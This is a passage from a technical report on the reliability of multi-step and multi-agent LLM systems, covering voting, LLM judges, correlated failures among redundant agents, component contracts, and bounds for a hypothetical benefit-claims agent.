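A few hard steps can greatly reduce the chance of an error-free run. If the model is right only 80% of the time on 100 of the million steps, that chance falls from 99% to 67% at k = 4. On a step where 60% of samples give the same wrong answer, voting makes an error more likely, and the first answer to lead by four votes is right only 16% of the time. The samples must also err independently, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

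Voting works best on small pieces of work. A sample that covers many steps is right only if every step is right, so long samples rarely agree on the right answer. With 99% accuracy per step and the same required lead in votes, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single steps, and blocks of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much. Sinha and colleagues used votes on answers that combined several steps, which may explain why they found that majority voting hardly lengthened the tasks their models could complete.

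### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini for each sampled move and required a lead of three votes. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

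Several conditions made this possible:

- The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each call needed only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It saw no history of earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning could not build up.
- Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count matching votes.
- The researchers knew the right answers in advance and could measure the error rate on a sample of moves before choosing k.
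- The error rate stayed about the same as the puzzle grew.

Errors also had to be nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Without this filter, the first two votes would both have been wrong on many more moves.

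Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle perfectly. They wanted to test whether LLM calls can form a long chain without failing, and for this kind of task the calls clearly can. The system's success rate is less certain, because by the reasoning used for failure-free tests, one successful run supports only a rate above 5%. The close match between the measured error rates and the theory is stronger evidence.

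Parts of the claims agent's work resemble MAKER's moves. Copying 300 payments from a bank statement, for example, involves small, separate steps with exact answers, so voting could make it very reliable. But deciding whether a medical report shows that someone cannot work is a single hard step, with no obvious way to divide it into parts that each have a clear answer. If the model misreads the legal test in most samples, adding votes will make that misreading more likely to win.

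### Repetition with a judge

When answers are too varied to match, a second model can judge each one. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, analyse a procedure that repeats a task N times, asks a judge about each answer and picks at random from those it accepts. Suppose the model is right with probability p. The judge accepts right answers with probability a (its true positive rate) and wrong ones with probability b (its false positive rate). If all runs are independent, the probability that the judge accepts nothing is

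(1 − pa − (1 − p)b)ᴺ,

and the probability that an accepted answer is wrong is

(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

More repetitions make it more likely that the judge accepts an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more trustworthy, because N does not appear in the second formula. Only a better model or a better judge can make it more trustworthy.

A system can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a single run accepts 25% of wrong answers, the majority of 17 independent runs accepts only 1.2% of them. Rautenberg and Schippkus confirmed their formulas on three tasks in which a small model had to find a particular word in a short text. They simulated the judge by flipping the correct verdict at random 25% of the time, which made its errors independent. The experiment therefore tests the formulas but not whether a real LLM judge's errors are independent.

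The claims agent's checker could act as a judge of this kind. It now holds 13.8% of claims for a caseworker, and the agency decides 0.49% of claims wrongly. If the agent instead decided each held claim again from scratch, with up to three attempts in total, the formulas predict that 0.3% of all claims would reach a caseworker and 0.56% would be decided wrongly.

That prediction is too optimistic because it gives every claim the same p. The claims the checker holds tend to be ones the deciding model often gets wrong. If the model is right on a claim only 5% of the time, half the answers the checker accepts for that claim are wrong. If the model always gets the claim wrong, the checker has a 14% chance of releasing a wrong decision within three attempts and a 64% chance within twenty. The agency should therefore allow few attempts and test the procedure on claims the checker held the first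 time.

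## Redundant agents and the failures they share

Rerunning one model on a hard claim tends to repeat its mistake. The agency could instead have three separate agents decide every claim and follow the majority. But even agents that never communicate can fail on the same claims, simply because those claims are hard.

### How hard demands defeat a vote

Suppose three agents vote on claims, 10% of which are hard. Each agent gets a random half of the hard claims wrong and all other claims right, so it fails on 5% of claims overall. If the agents failed independently, at least two of them would fail on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of claims. But all the failures fall on hard claims, where each agent is wrong half the time, so the majority is also wrong half the time. The vote therefore fails on 5% of claims, as often as a single agent.

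Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general case for programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. They define θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For agents, θ(x) is the probability that an agent fails on demand x. If N agents vote and N is odd, the probability that the majority fails on x is

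Σ C(N, i) θ(x)ⁱ (1 − θ(x))ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from (N + 1)/2 to N.

The system's failure rate is the average of this probability over the operational profile.

In this model, two agents both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ². If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every demand is equally hard. In the example, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if failures were independent.

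In each row below, a single agent fails on 5% of claims.

| Where the failures fall | Three agents vote | Five agents vote | Very many agents vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every claim | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 25% chance on a fifth of claims | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 50% chance on a tenth of claims | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% chance on a sixteenth of claims | 5.6% | 5.9% | 6.25% |

In the last row, voting makes the system worse. The failure rate of a large vote depends on how many demands each agent is more likely than not to fail. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the correlation between two agents does not determine this rate. If agents fail on 49% of hard claims, a large enough vote gets nearly all the hard claims right, but at 51% it gets nearly all of them wrong, although the correlation is almost the same.

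### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

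The programs then ran on a million further tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. Yet several programs failed on the same test far more often than expected, and on some tests eight failed. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle enclosing three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which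 can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 over every possible group of three. The worst group failed on 419 tests and the worst single program on 10,469. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting that one program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. But voting also reduced the effect of the shared mistake, because only a minority of programs had it. A vote among all 48 programs would have made no errors, because only 21 of them ever failed.

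Any of the 27 faultless programs would have done just as well alone, but the 200 tests could not identify them. A tester needs about 7,150 random tests to have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million.

### Two agents from one model

Copies of one model share more than the difficulty of the task. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often such copies fail together, registering their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. Each of the 18,000 missions was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening customers against a watchlist, in which one agent handed its work to another. Fixed code checked whether each agent had followed its rules, so no LLM judge could add shared errors.

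The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or one from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Both fail, as a share of missions where either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
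| Different model, same vendor | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model and vendor | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, and it would be 1 if the agents failed independently. Changing the model greatly reduced the ratio, but the agents' failures were still far from independent.

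Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a further fall. The share of joint failures rose because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often failed alone. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to such differences in ability, fell slightly, but this could be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data, but the finding that sharing a model matters also holds on the measure they had registered. The vendor comparison used only one model from each vendor, so it does not show that the choice of vendor never matters.

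A handoff also differs from redundancy, because bad work by the first agent can cause the second to fail. In smaller secondary experiments, the agents worked separately. Both copies of Mistral Small still failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one did, and changing one of the models again reduced the overlap. These figures are more relevant to voting than the 90% figure. All the experiments used a low temperature of 0.2, which probably made the copies more alike. The main experiments also used only mid-sized models.

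Shared failures have the opposite effect on a chain, where both agents must succeed. Multiplying the two success rates predicts that 38% of the same-model missions succeed, but 60% did. An agency that assumes independence therefore underestimates this chain and overestimates a redundant pair made from the same agents. (Bhardwaj and colleagues also derive a reliability bound that does not need the assumption.)

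### Different models with the same mistakes

Studies of larger groups of models also find that errors overlap strongly between vendors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

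Some of this agreement arises because the models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different vendors will fail differently.

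One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent agents would provide as much information. If every pair of N agents has error correlation ρ, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges.

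Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error. These figures may therefore overstate the overlap on questions with known answers.

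### A vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a narrow task with a clear right answer. An agent reads images of a European Chemicals Agency web page and lists the hazard codes for a substance. Its answer is correct only if the whole list matches the agency's record. Three models each did this ten times for nine substances, and a voter kept every code that most of them reported.

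| System | Failures in the test | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of substances in real use have more than one hazard code. Their ranges reflect different starting assumptions about the models and do not include sampling error.

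The vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If two weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote a stronger model that is right. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed on 10% of runs and Qwen on 43%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about three of 70 runs, but they never failed together.

That result is weak evidence of independence because the sample is small. Of the seven substances with several codes, Gemini failed on one and Qwen on three others. If those failures had fallen on substances at random, the chance of no overlap would be four in seven. Tunctürk and colleagues also chose the nine substances by hand. When they counted substances instead of runs, the estimated failure rate was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5 mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the predicted vote, so the test cannot show which is better.

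The voter is also a single point of failure. If it fails with probability v, and at least two agents fail with probability Φ, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

Adding agents can reduce Φ, but it cannot bring the failure rate below v. If the voter fails on 5% of demands, the predicted rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, close to that of Gemini alone.

The vote failed only once in the test, because of its combining rule. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the voter kept a code only if both of the other models reported it. Qwen left out a code that GPT-5 mini had reported, and the voter dropped it. Gemini's answer could have supplied the second vote. A developer therefore needs to test how the voter handles a missing agent, as well as how it counts votes.

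Tunctürk and colleagues represent common-cause failure with γ, the share of the best agent's failures whose cause defeats all three agents. Raising γ from zero to one increases the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect is small partly because γ applies only to the best agent's failures, which are rare. γ also cannot represent a cause that defeats only the two weaker agents, which is enough to lose the vote. If all of Gemini's failures had coincided with Qwen's, the vote would have failed on 10% of runs for substances with several codes.

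### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They say that voting among agents with a 5% error rate can reduce errors to 3.4 per million actions, the manufacturing target known as Six Sigma. Their system breaks work into small actions, assigns five agents to each, and adds more, up to 13 in total, when the vote is close. If errors were independent, a majority of 13 such agents would be wrong on only about one action in a million.

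Patel and colleagues justify treating errors as independent by giving each run a different random seed. A new seed changes the random part of a model's answers, but a model that misapplies a rule will usually misapply it with any seed. Their own results show an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature, and about 0.08 between different model families.

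Even the lowest of these figures is incompatible with the target. Their formula for correlated errors gives a failure rate of

(1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where P is the failure rate of an independent vote and p is the error rate of one agent. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.08, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because their expression solves for 1 − ρ instead of ρ. The correct limit for 13 agents is about 0.00005. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Patel and colleagues report exactly 3.4 errors per million in each of three business uses, but supporting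 that rate by testing alone would take about 880,000 actions without an error. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share.

### Choosing agents that fail differently

The choice of model has the largest measured effect on whether agents fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the programs. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain expected if failures were independent, compared with 44% for three programs from a mixture of models. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it from 41% to 44%.

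Some pairs of models did much better than others. Voting among programs written by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of its problems, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97%. These figures exclude programs that failed three basic tests. The agency should therefore compare a proposed vote with its best single agent, because beating the average agent is much easier.

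Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. A vote may therefore help least on unusual claims, where the agency most needs it.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures. The first study counted identical wrong answers, while the second counted failures on the same test. The agency would do better to measure the overlap on its own claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. Among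 pairs of runs in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

Changing the models does not remove causes of failure outside them, such as an outdated rule from a shared retriever. Separate retrievers help only if they do not use the same outdated source. Ambiguous instructions are another shared cause, and rewriting them can improve every agent at once. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a specification that allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different results in borderline cases.

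### Where redundancy works

Redundancy is most useful when nobody knows in advance which agent is best. In the chemical test, the vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. A team that had picked Qwen, perhaps because it could run the model on its own computers, would have gained a great deal from adding the other two models, while one that already knew GPT-5 mini was best would have gained little or nothing.

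Voting also works better when there are many ways to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* notes that the right answer can win even if most agents are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. If 40% of agents calculate the right payment and the rest split evenly among ten wrong sums, each wrong sum gets 6% of the vote. A decision to grant or refuse a claim has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it.

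Disagreement can also serve as a warning. In the example with 10% hard claims, the agents are much more useful for finding doubtful claims than for settling them by vote. A majority vote sends out wrong decisions on 5% of claims. If the agency instead releases a decision only when all three agents agree, and sends the rest to a caseworker, wrong decisions fall to 1.25% of claims, because all three agents are wrong on one hard claim in eight. The caseworkers receive 7.5% of claims.

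Engineers have long used redundant programs in this way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a persistent difference between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. Eckhardt and Lee counted even a detected disagreement as a failure, because they assumed that a critical system might have no safe alternative. The agency has a safe alternative, as long as its caseworkers can handle the extra claims. The caseworkers would also need to recheck some claims on which all the agents agree, because comparing agents cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

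## Deriving a system guarantee from evidence on its components

A developer can usually test a retriever, a deciding model and a checker separately before running them together. To draw a conclusion about the whole agent from those results, the developer also needs to know what each component needs from the others and how often the components fail on the same claims.

### Contracts between components

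A contract sets out what a component may assume and what it must deliver. Bertrand Meyer developed contracts in the 1980s for ordinary software design. They are attractive because they compose. If every component delivers what the next one assumes, a claim about the whole system follows from claims about its parts.

In the claims agent, the retriever's contract could require it to deliver the rules in force on the date of the claim. Given those rules, the deciding model would have to name one of them in every award it makes. Given such an award, the payment code would have to pay no more than the named rule allows. If all three components meet their contracts, no payment exceeds the limit in force on the date of the claim.

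The argument fails if the contracts do not quite fit together. Suppose the retriever's contract refers to the date of the claim, but the deciding model assumes rules from the date when the claimant fell ill. Both components can then keep their contracts while the agent decides wrongly. Bhardwaj and colleagues give four conditions for connecting two agents:

- The second agent accepts the format of the first agent's output.
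- What the first agent delivers, together with a condition on the handoff, implies what the second assumes.
- The first agent's rules allow nothing that the second agent's rules prohibit.
- If the first agent recovers from an error, the result still meets the second agent's assumptions.

The last condition is easy to overlook. For example, a retriever that times out might recover by returning a saved copy of the rules, which could be last year's. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software does not check any of these conditions, so whoever connects the agents must check them.

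An agent's contract also has to allow more than one good result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines acceptable outcomes as a class that can include declining to answer or passing the case to somebody else. Under this definition, the 13.8% of claims that the claims agent holds for a caseworker could count as successes. An agent that held every claim would then have a perfect record, so the agency would also need to limit how often the agent holds claims.

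### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Nobody can prove that an LLM will always read a medical report correctly. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore proposes contracts that an agent keeps with a stated probability. Each contract contains hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. For the claims agent, a hard rule might forbid opening another person's file, and a soft rule might require polite letters.

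The contract has three parameters, p, δ and k. Over a session of fixed length, the agent must meet two requirements:

- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever it breaks more than a share δ of its soft rules, it gets back within that share in at most k steps.

With ten soft rules, δ = 10% and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to recover. The probability p applies to each requirement separately. If p is 95%, the agent might fail one requirement in 5% of sessions and the other in a different 5%, so the contract ensures only that it meets both in at least 90% of sessions.

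Recovery helps here, as in other long chains. If each of 100 independent steps complies with probability 99%, about 37% of sessions pass without a violation. In Bhardwaj's example, the agent recovers from 95% of its violations, so at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%, of sessions end without an unrepaired violation. This bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, because it adds probabilities instead of multiplying them.

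Even with recovery, the chance of having no unrepaired violation after n independent steps is 0.9995ⁿ, which falls exponentially. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery changes the decline in compliance from exponential to linear, but only the bound is linear. Recovery allows sessions about twenty times as long at the same risk, but it doesn't help with hard rules, because a single violation of one breaks the contract.

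This framework also doesn't necessarily enforce its hard rules. In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models, compliance with them ranged from 88% to 100%. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design in which the agent submits proofs with its tool calls to a gate. Once such a contract starts, it holds at every instant, whatever calls and proofs the agent proposes, provided that a mathematical model covers every state the system can reach, including through outside interactions. Restricting what the agent can access makes this condition easier to establish.

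Connecting probabilistic contracts also requires that the agents' failures be independent. Suppose two agents each keep their contracts 95% of the time and the handoff between them is always sound. Multiplying the two rates gives 90.3% for the pair, but this is valid only if the second agent's chance of success does not depend on whether the first kept its contract. A badly scanned medical file could easily cause both to fail. Bhardwaj included independence as a condition of the framework but did not test it. Six months later, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model were far from independent.

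### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

The components' separate success rates limit how well or badly the system can do, even when we don't know how their failures are related. If three components each fail on 5% of claims, all three succeed on between 85% and 95% of claims. The rate is 85% if their failures never coincide and 95% if they always do. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

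The table applies the same reasoning to three ways of combining components that are each 95% reliable.

| System | Measure | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: all three must succeed | Success rate | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| Backups: one success is enough | Failure rate | 0% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Majority vote: two must succeed | Failure rate | 0% | 0.7% | 7.5% |

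Wrongly assuming independence overstates the chain's success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, but it can understate the failure rate of the backups by a factor of 400. Dependence therefore matters far more for redundancy than for short chains of good components. In the worst case, dependence makes the majority vote less reliable than one component alone. The three components make a total of 15 mistakes per 100 claims, and if exactly two of them are wrong whenever any is wrong, the majority vote is wrong on 7.5% of claims.

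For longer chains, the guaranteed minimum soon becomes useless.

| Components, each 95% reliable | Guaranteed minimum | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% |

The minimum rate at which all components succeed together is 1 minus the sum of their failure rates. For m components, this minimum is zero when their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less. For example, if four components each succeed on 75% of the claims, each could fail on a different quarter, leaving no claim on which all four succeed.

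These figures treat the components' success rates as known. Suppose instead that each component got 190 of 200 test claims right. For all three bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs about 98.3% confidence, which gives an upper limit of 9.4% on each failure rate. The guaranteed minimum for the chain then falls from 85% to 72%. For this short chain, the small tests lower the guarantee far more than the lack of information about dependence does.

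### Measuring how often components succeed together

Knowing how often pairs of components succeed on the same claims can narrow these ranges considerably. Suppose all three components are again 95% reliable and each pair succeeds together on 93% of claims. Both patterns below fit those rates exactly.

| Out of 100 claims | Least successful pattern | Most successful pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 91 | 93 |
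| Exactly one fails | 6 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 6 |
| All three fail | 3 | 1 |

The chain's success rate must therefore lie between 91% and 93%, instead of between 85% and 95%. If the components were backups for one another, they would all fail together on 1% to 3% of claims, far more than the 1 in 8,000 expected if their failures were independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this idea into a certificate, meaning a lower confidence bound on the reliability of a composed system. Their procedure has four steps:

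1. Run the components on the same tasks and record which ones succeed on each task.
2. Calculate how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and, if there are enough components, how often each group of three does.
3. Put an exact confidence interval around each rate, dividing a total error allowance of 5% among them.
4. List every possible pattern of successes and failures, and find the probabilities for these patterns that fit all the intervals but make complete success as rare as possible.

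The last step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. Four components give 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If the intervals are correct, the bound holds for any form of dependence between components, because the true form is among those considered. The tasks must still be independent draws from the same mix.

They tested this on four copies of one model over 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The certificate guaranteed at least 24.6% when it used single components and pairs, and at least 41.2% when it also used groups of three. Without sampling error, groups of three would have narrowed the possible range to between 52.7% and 53.4%, so most of the gap between 41.2% and 53.3% comes from the limited number of tasks.

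Adding rates can weaken the certificate, because each interval gets a smaller share of the error allowance and becomes wider. Dividing the allowance among all 14 rates in advance prevents this. In the experiment, this division lowered the bound based on ten rates by one percentage point.

Counting complete successes directly would have used these data better than the certificate did. The researchers could do this because the four copies had run on the same tasks, and an exact bound on that count would be about 50%. The certificate is more useful when developers have tested components in pairs or threes but not all together. The software uses the certificate unless someone states that the whole system ran from end to end, so forgetting to state this makes the bound weaker but still valid.

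The number of components is another limit, because fifty components have about 10¹⁵ patterns, too many to list. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest certifying smaller groups and combining the results, but they have not measured how much precision that would lose.

They also offer an anytime-valid version, which applies the betting test used for monitoring to the whole system's results. The test uses only whether the system succeeded, so dependence between components does not affect it. In simulations of a system exactly at the minimum acceptable reliability, the test wrongly certified it in at most 4.7% of runs.

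Dependence between tasks can still make such a certificate misleading. Suppose a coin toss during installation decides whether a system always succeeds or always fails. A gambler betting against a success rate of 50% or less can multiply their money by 1.5 with each success, and so has over 20 times the original stake after eight successes. The half of installations that always succeed would therefore receive a certificate. It would be correct for each of them, but a buyer who relied on it for a new installation would have an even chance of getting a system that always fails.

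### When more data make a guarantee worse

A less cautious approach is to fit a statistical model of how components fail together. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the claim, explains all the dependence between their failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a confidence bound based on such a model can become less trustworthy with more data.

Their example has three components that each succeed on 60% of tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The fitted model estimates that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks, but another pattern with the same rates for single components and pairs gives 33.0%. More data on single components and pairs cannot distinguish between the two. If the true rate is 33.0%, more data will narrow the confidence interval around 39.2% until it excludes the true rate.

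In simulations where the true rate was 33.0%, a lower bound meant to be correct 95% of the time performed as follows.

| Tasks in the sample | Bound from the fitted model was correct |
|---|---|
| 250 | 36% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

When the fitted model matched the true pattern, its bound was correct 94% to 96% of the time. The linear-programming bound was correct in every simulation of both kinds. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the least favourable pattern, so the table shows how badly a fitted model can fail but not how often it would fail that badly on real systems. They use the model only as a diagnostic. If its estimate is far above the certificate, measuring larger groups of components may be worthwhile.

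### Components that are consistent alone but not together

Components can also contradict one another even when each gives a reasonable answer. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which sector would produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. The agent gave each of four specialists one of the four possible answers, and each specialist estimated the probability of its answer without knowing about the others. The four probabilities added up to 250%, but they should have added up to 100% because exactly one of the answers had to be right.

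Kotawala measures the conflict by the distance from the agent's answers to the nearest consistent set. For m outcomes of which exactly one must occur, this is usually

|sum of the probabilities − 1| / √m.

The distance here is 1.5/2, or 0.75. In the nearest consistent set, each estimate is 37.5 percentage points lower. Anyone who knows how the questions are related can calculate this distance while the agent is running, without waiting for the right answers.

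Kotawala proves that when each component answers its own questions and the agent only collects the answers, consistent components guarantee a consistent system only if no constraint links one component's questions to another's. If every component answered every question consistently, the agent could stay consistent by averaging their answers, but it would need several times as many model calls.

In tests of four LLMs on 1,876 groups of related questions, answers conflicted in 33% to 94% of the groups. Giving the models retrieved information, telling them how the questions were related, and asking another LLM to combine the answers either failed to solve the problem or made it worse. Replacing the answers with the nearest consistent set removed the conflicts. This correction can never move the answers further overall from the true probabilities if those probabilities obey the assumed constraints,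 but it can make the answers worse if the constraints are wrong.

The claims agent might ask three specialists how likely it is that a claimant can work full-time, part-time or not at all, with each specialist assessing one of these outcomes. If they answer 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 150%, and the agent's decision could depend on which answer it reads first. The correction gives about 43%, 33% and 23%, which are consistent, but all three specialists may still have misread the medical report. The agency therefore needs a contract for the group as well as one for each specialist, and must separately check whether the answers are right.

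### Replacing a neural network with a table of probabilities

In some systems, a component's errors affect its own later inputs. Probabilistic model checking can handle such loops by representing the system as a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them, and calculating the chance of reaching a bad state.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller steers based on these estimates. The network and the images are too complex to analyse directly, so the paper replaces them with a table of how often the network made each error on 11,108 test images.

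| True heading | Network estimates straight | Network estimates left | Network estimates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. Together, the tables imply that a plane on the centre line and heading straight has a 26.6% chance of turning right at the first step. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the permitted angle of 35 degrees, so the probability of this sequence is about 1%. A model checker called PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and took less than a tenth of a second to do so for 30 steps.

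The researchers also added a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images passed, and the network estimated the heading correctly on 76% of those, compared with 70% without the guard. Model checking showed that the guard made both leaving the taxiway and turning too far much less likely. The calculation thus shows how improving one component affects the safety of the whole system, which testing the network alone could not show.

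This calculation relies on independence too. The model treats errors in distance and heading as independent, and it draws a new error from the tables at every step, regardless of earlier errors. But glare could affect both estimates and last for many images. In the version with the guard, the system stops after ten rejected images in a row. If rejections are independent, the chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images never changes and that the test images represent it.

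The tables contain sampling error too. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the system's failure probabilities, but only for four steps, the most they could finish within a two-hour limit. They also left out errors that never appeared in the test images. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of up to 0.14% would be compatible with that result.

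The agency could use the same method to study its memory. Suppose the deciding model is wrong on 5% of claims when the retriever finds a correct precedent and on 50% when it finds a wrong one, and the latest similar case always serves as the precedent. The long-run error rate e then satisfies

e = 0.5e + 0.05(1 − e),

which gives 9.1%. A test that supplied only correct precedents would report 5%.

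### Can a provider add up component assessments?

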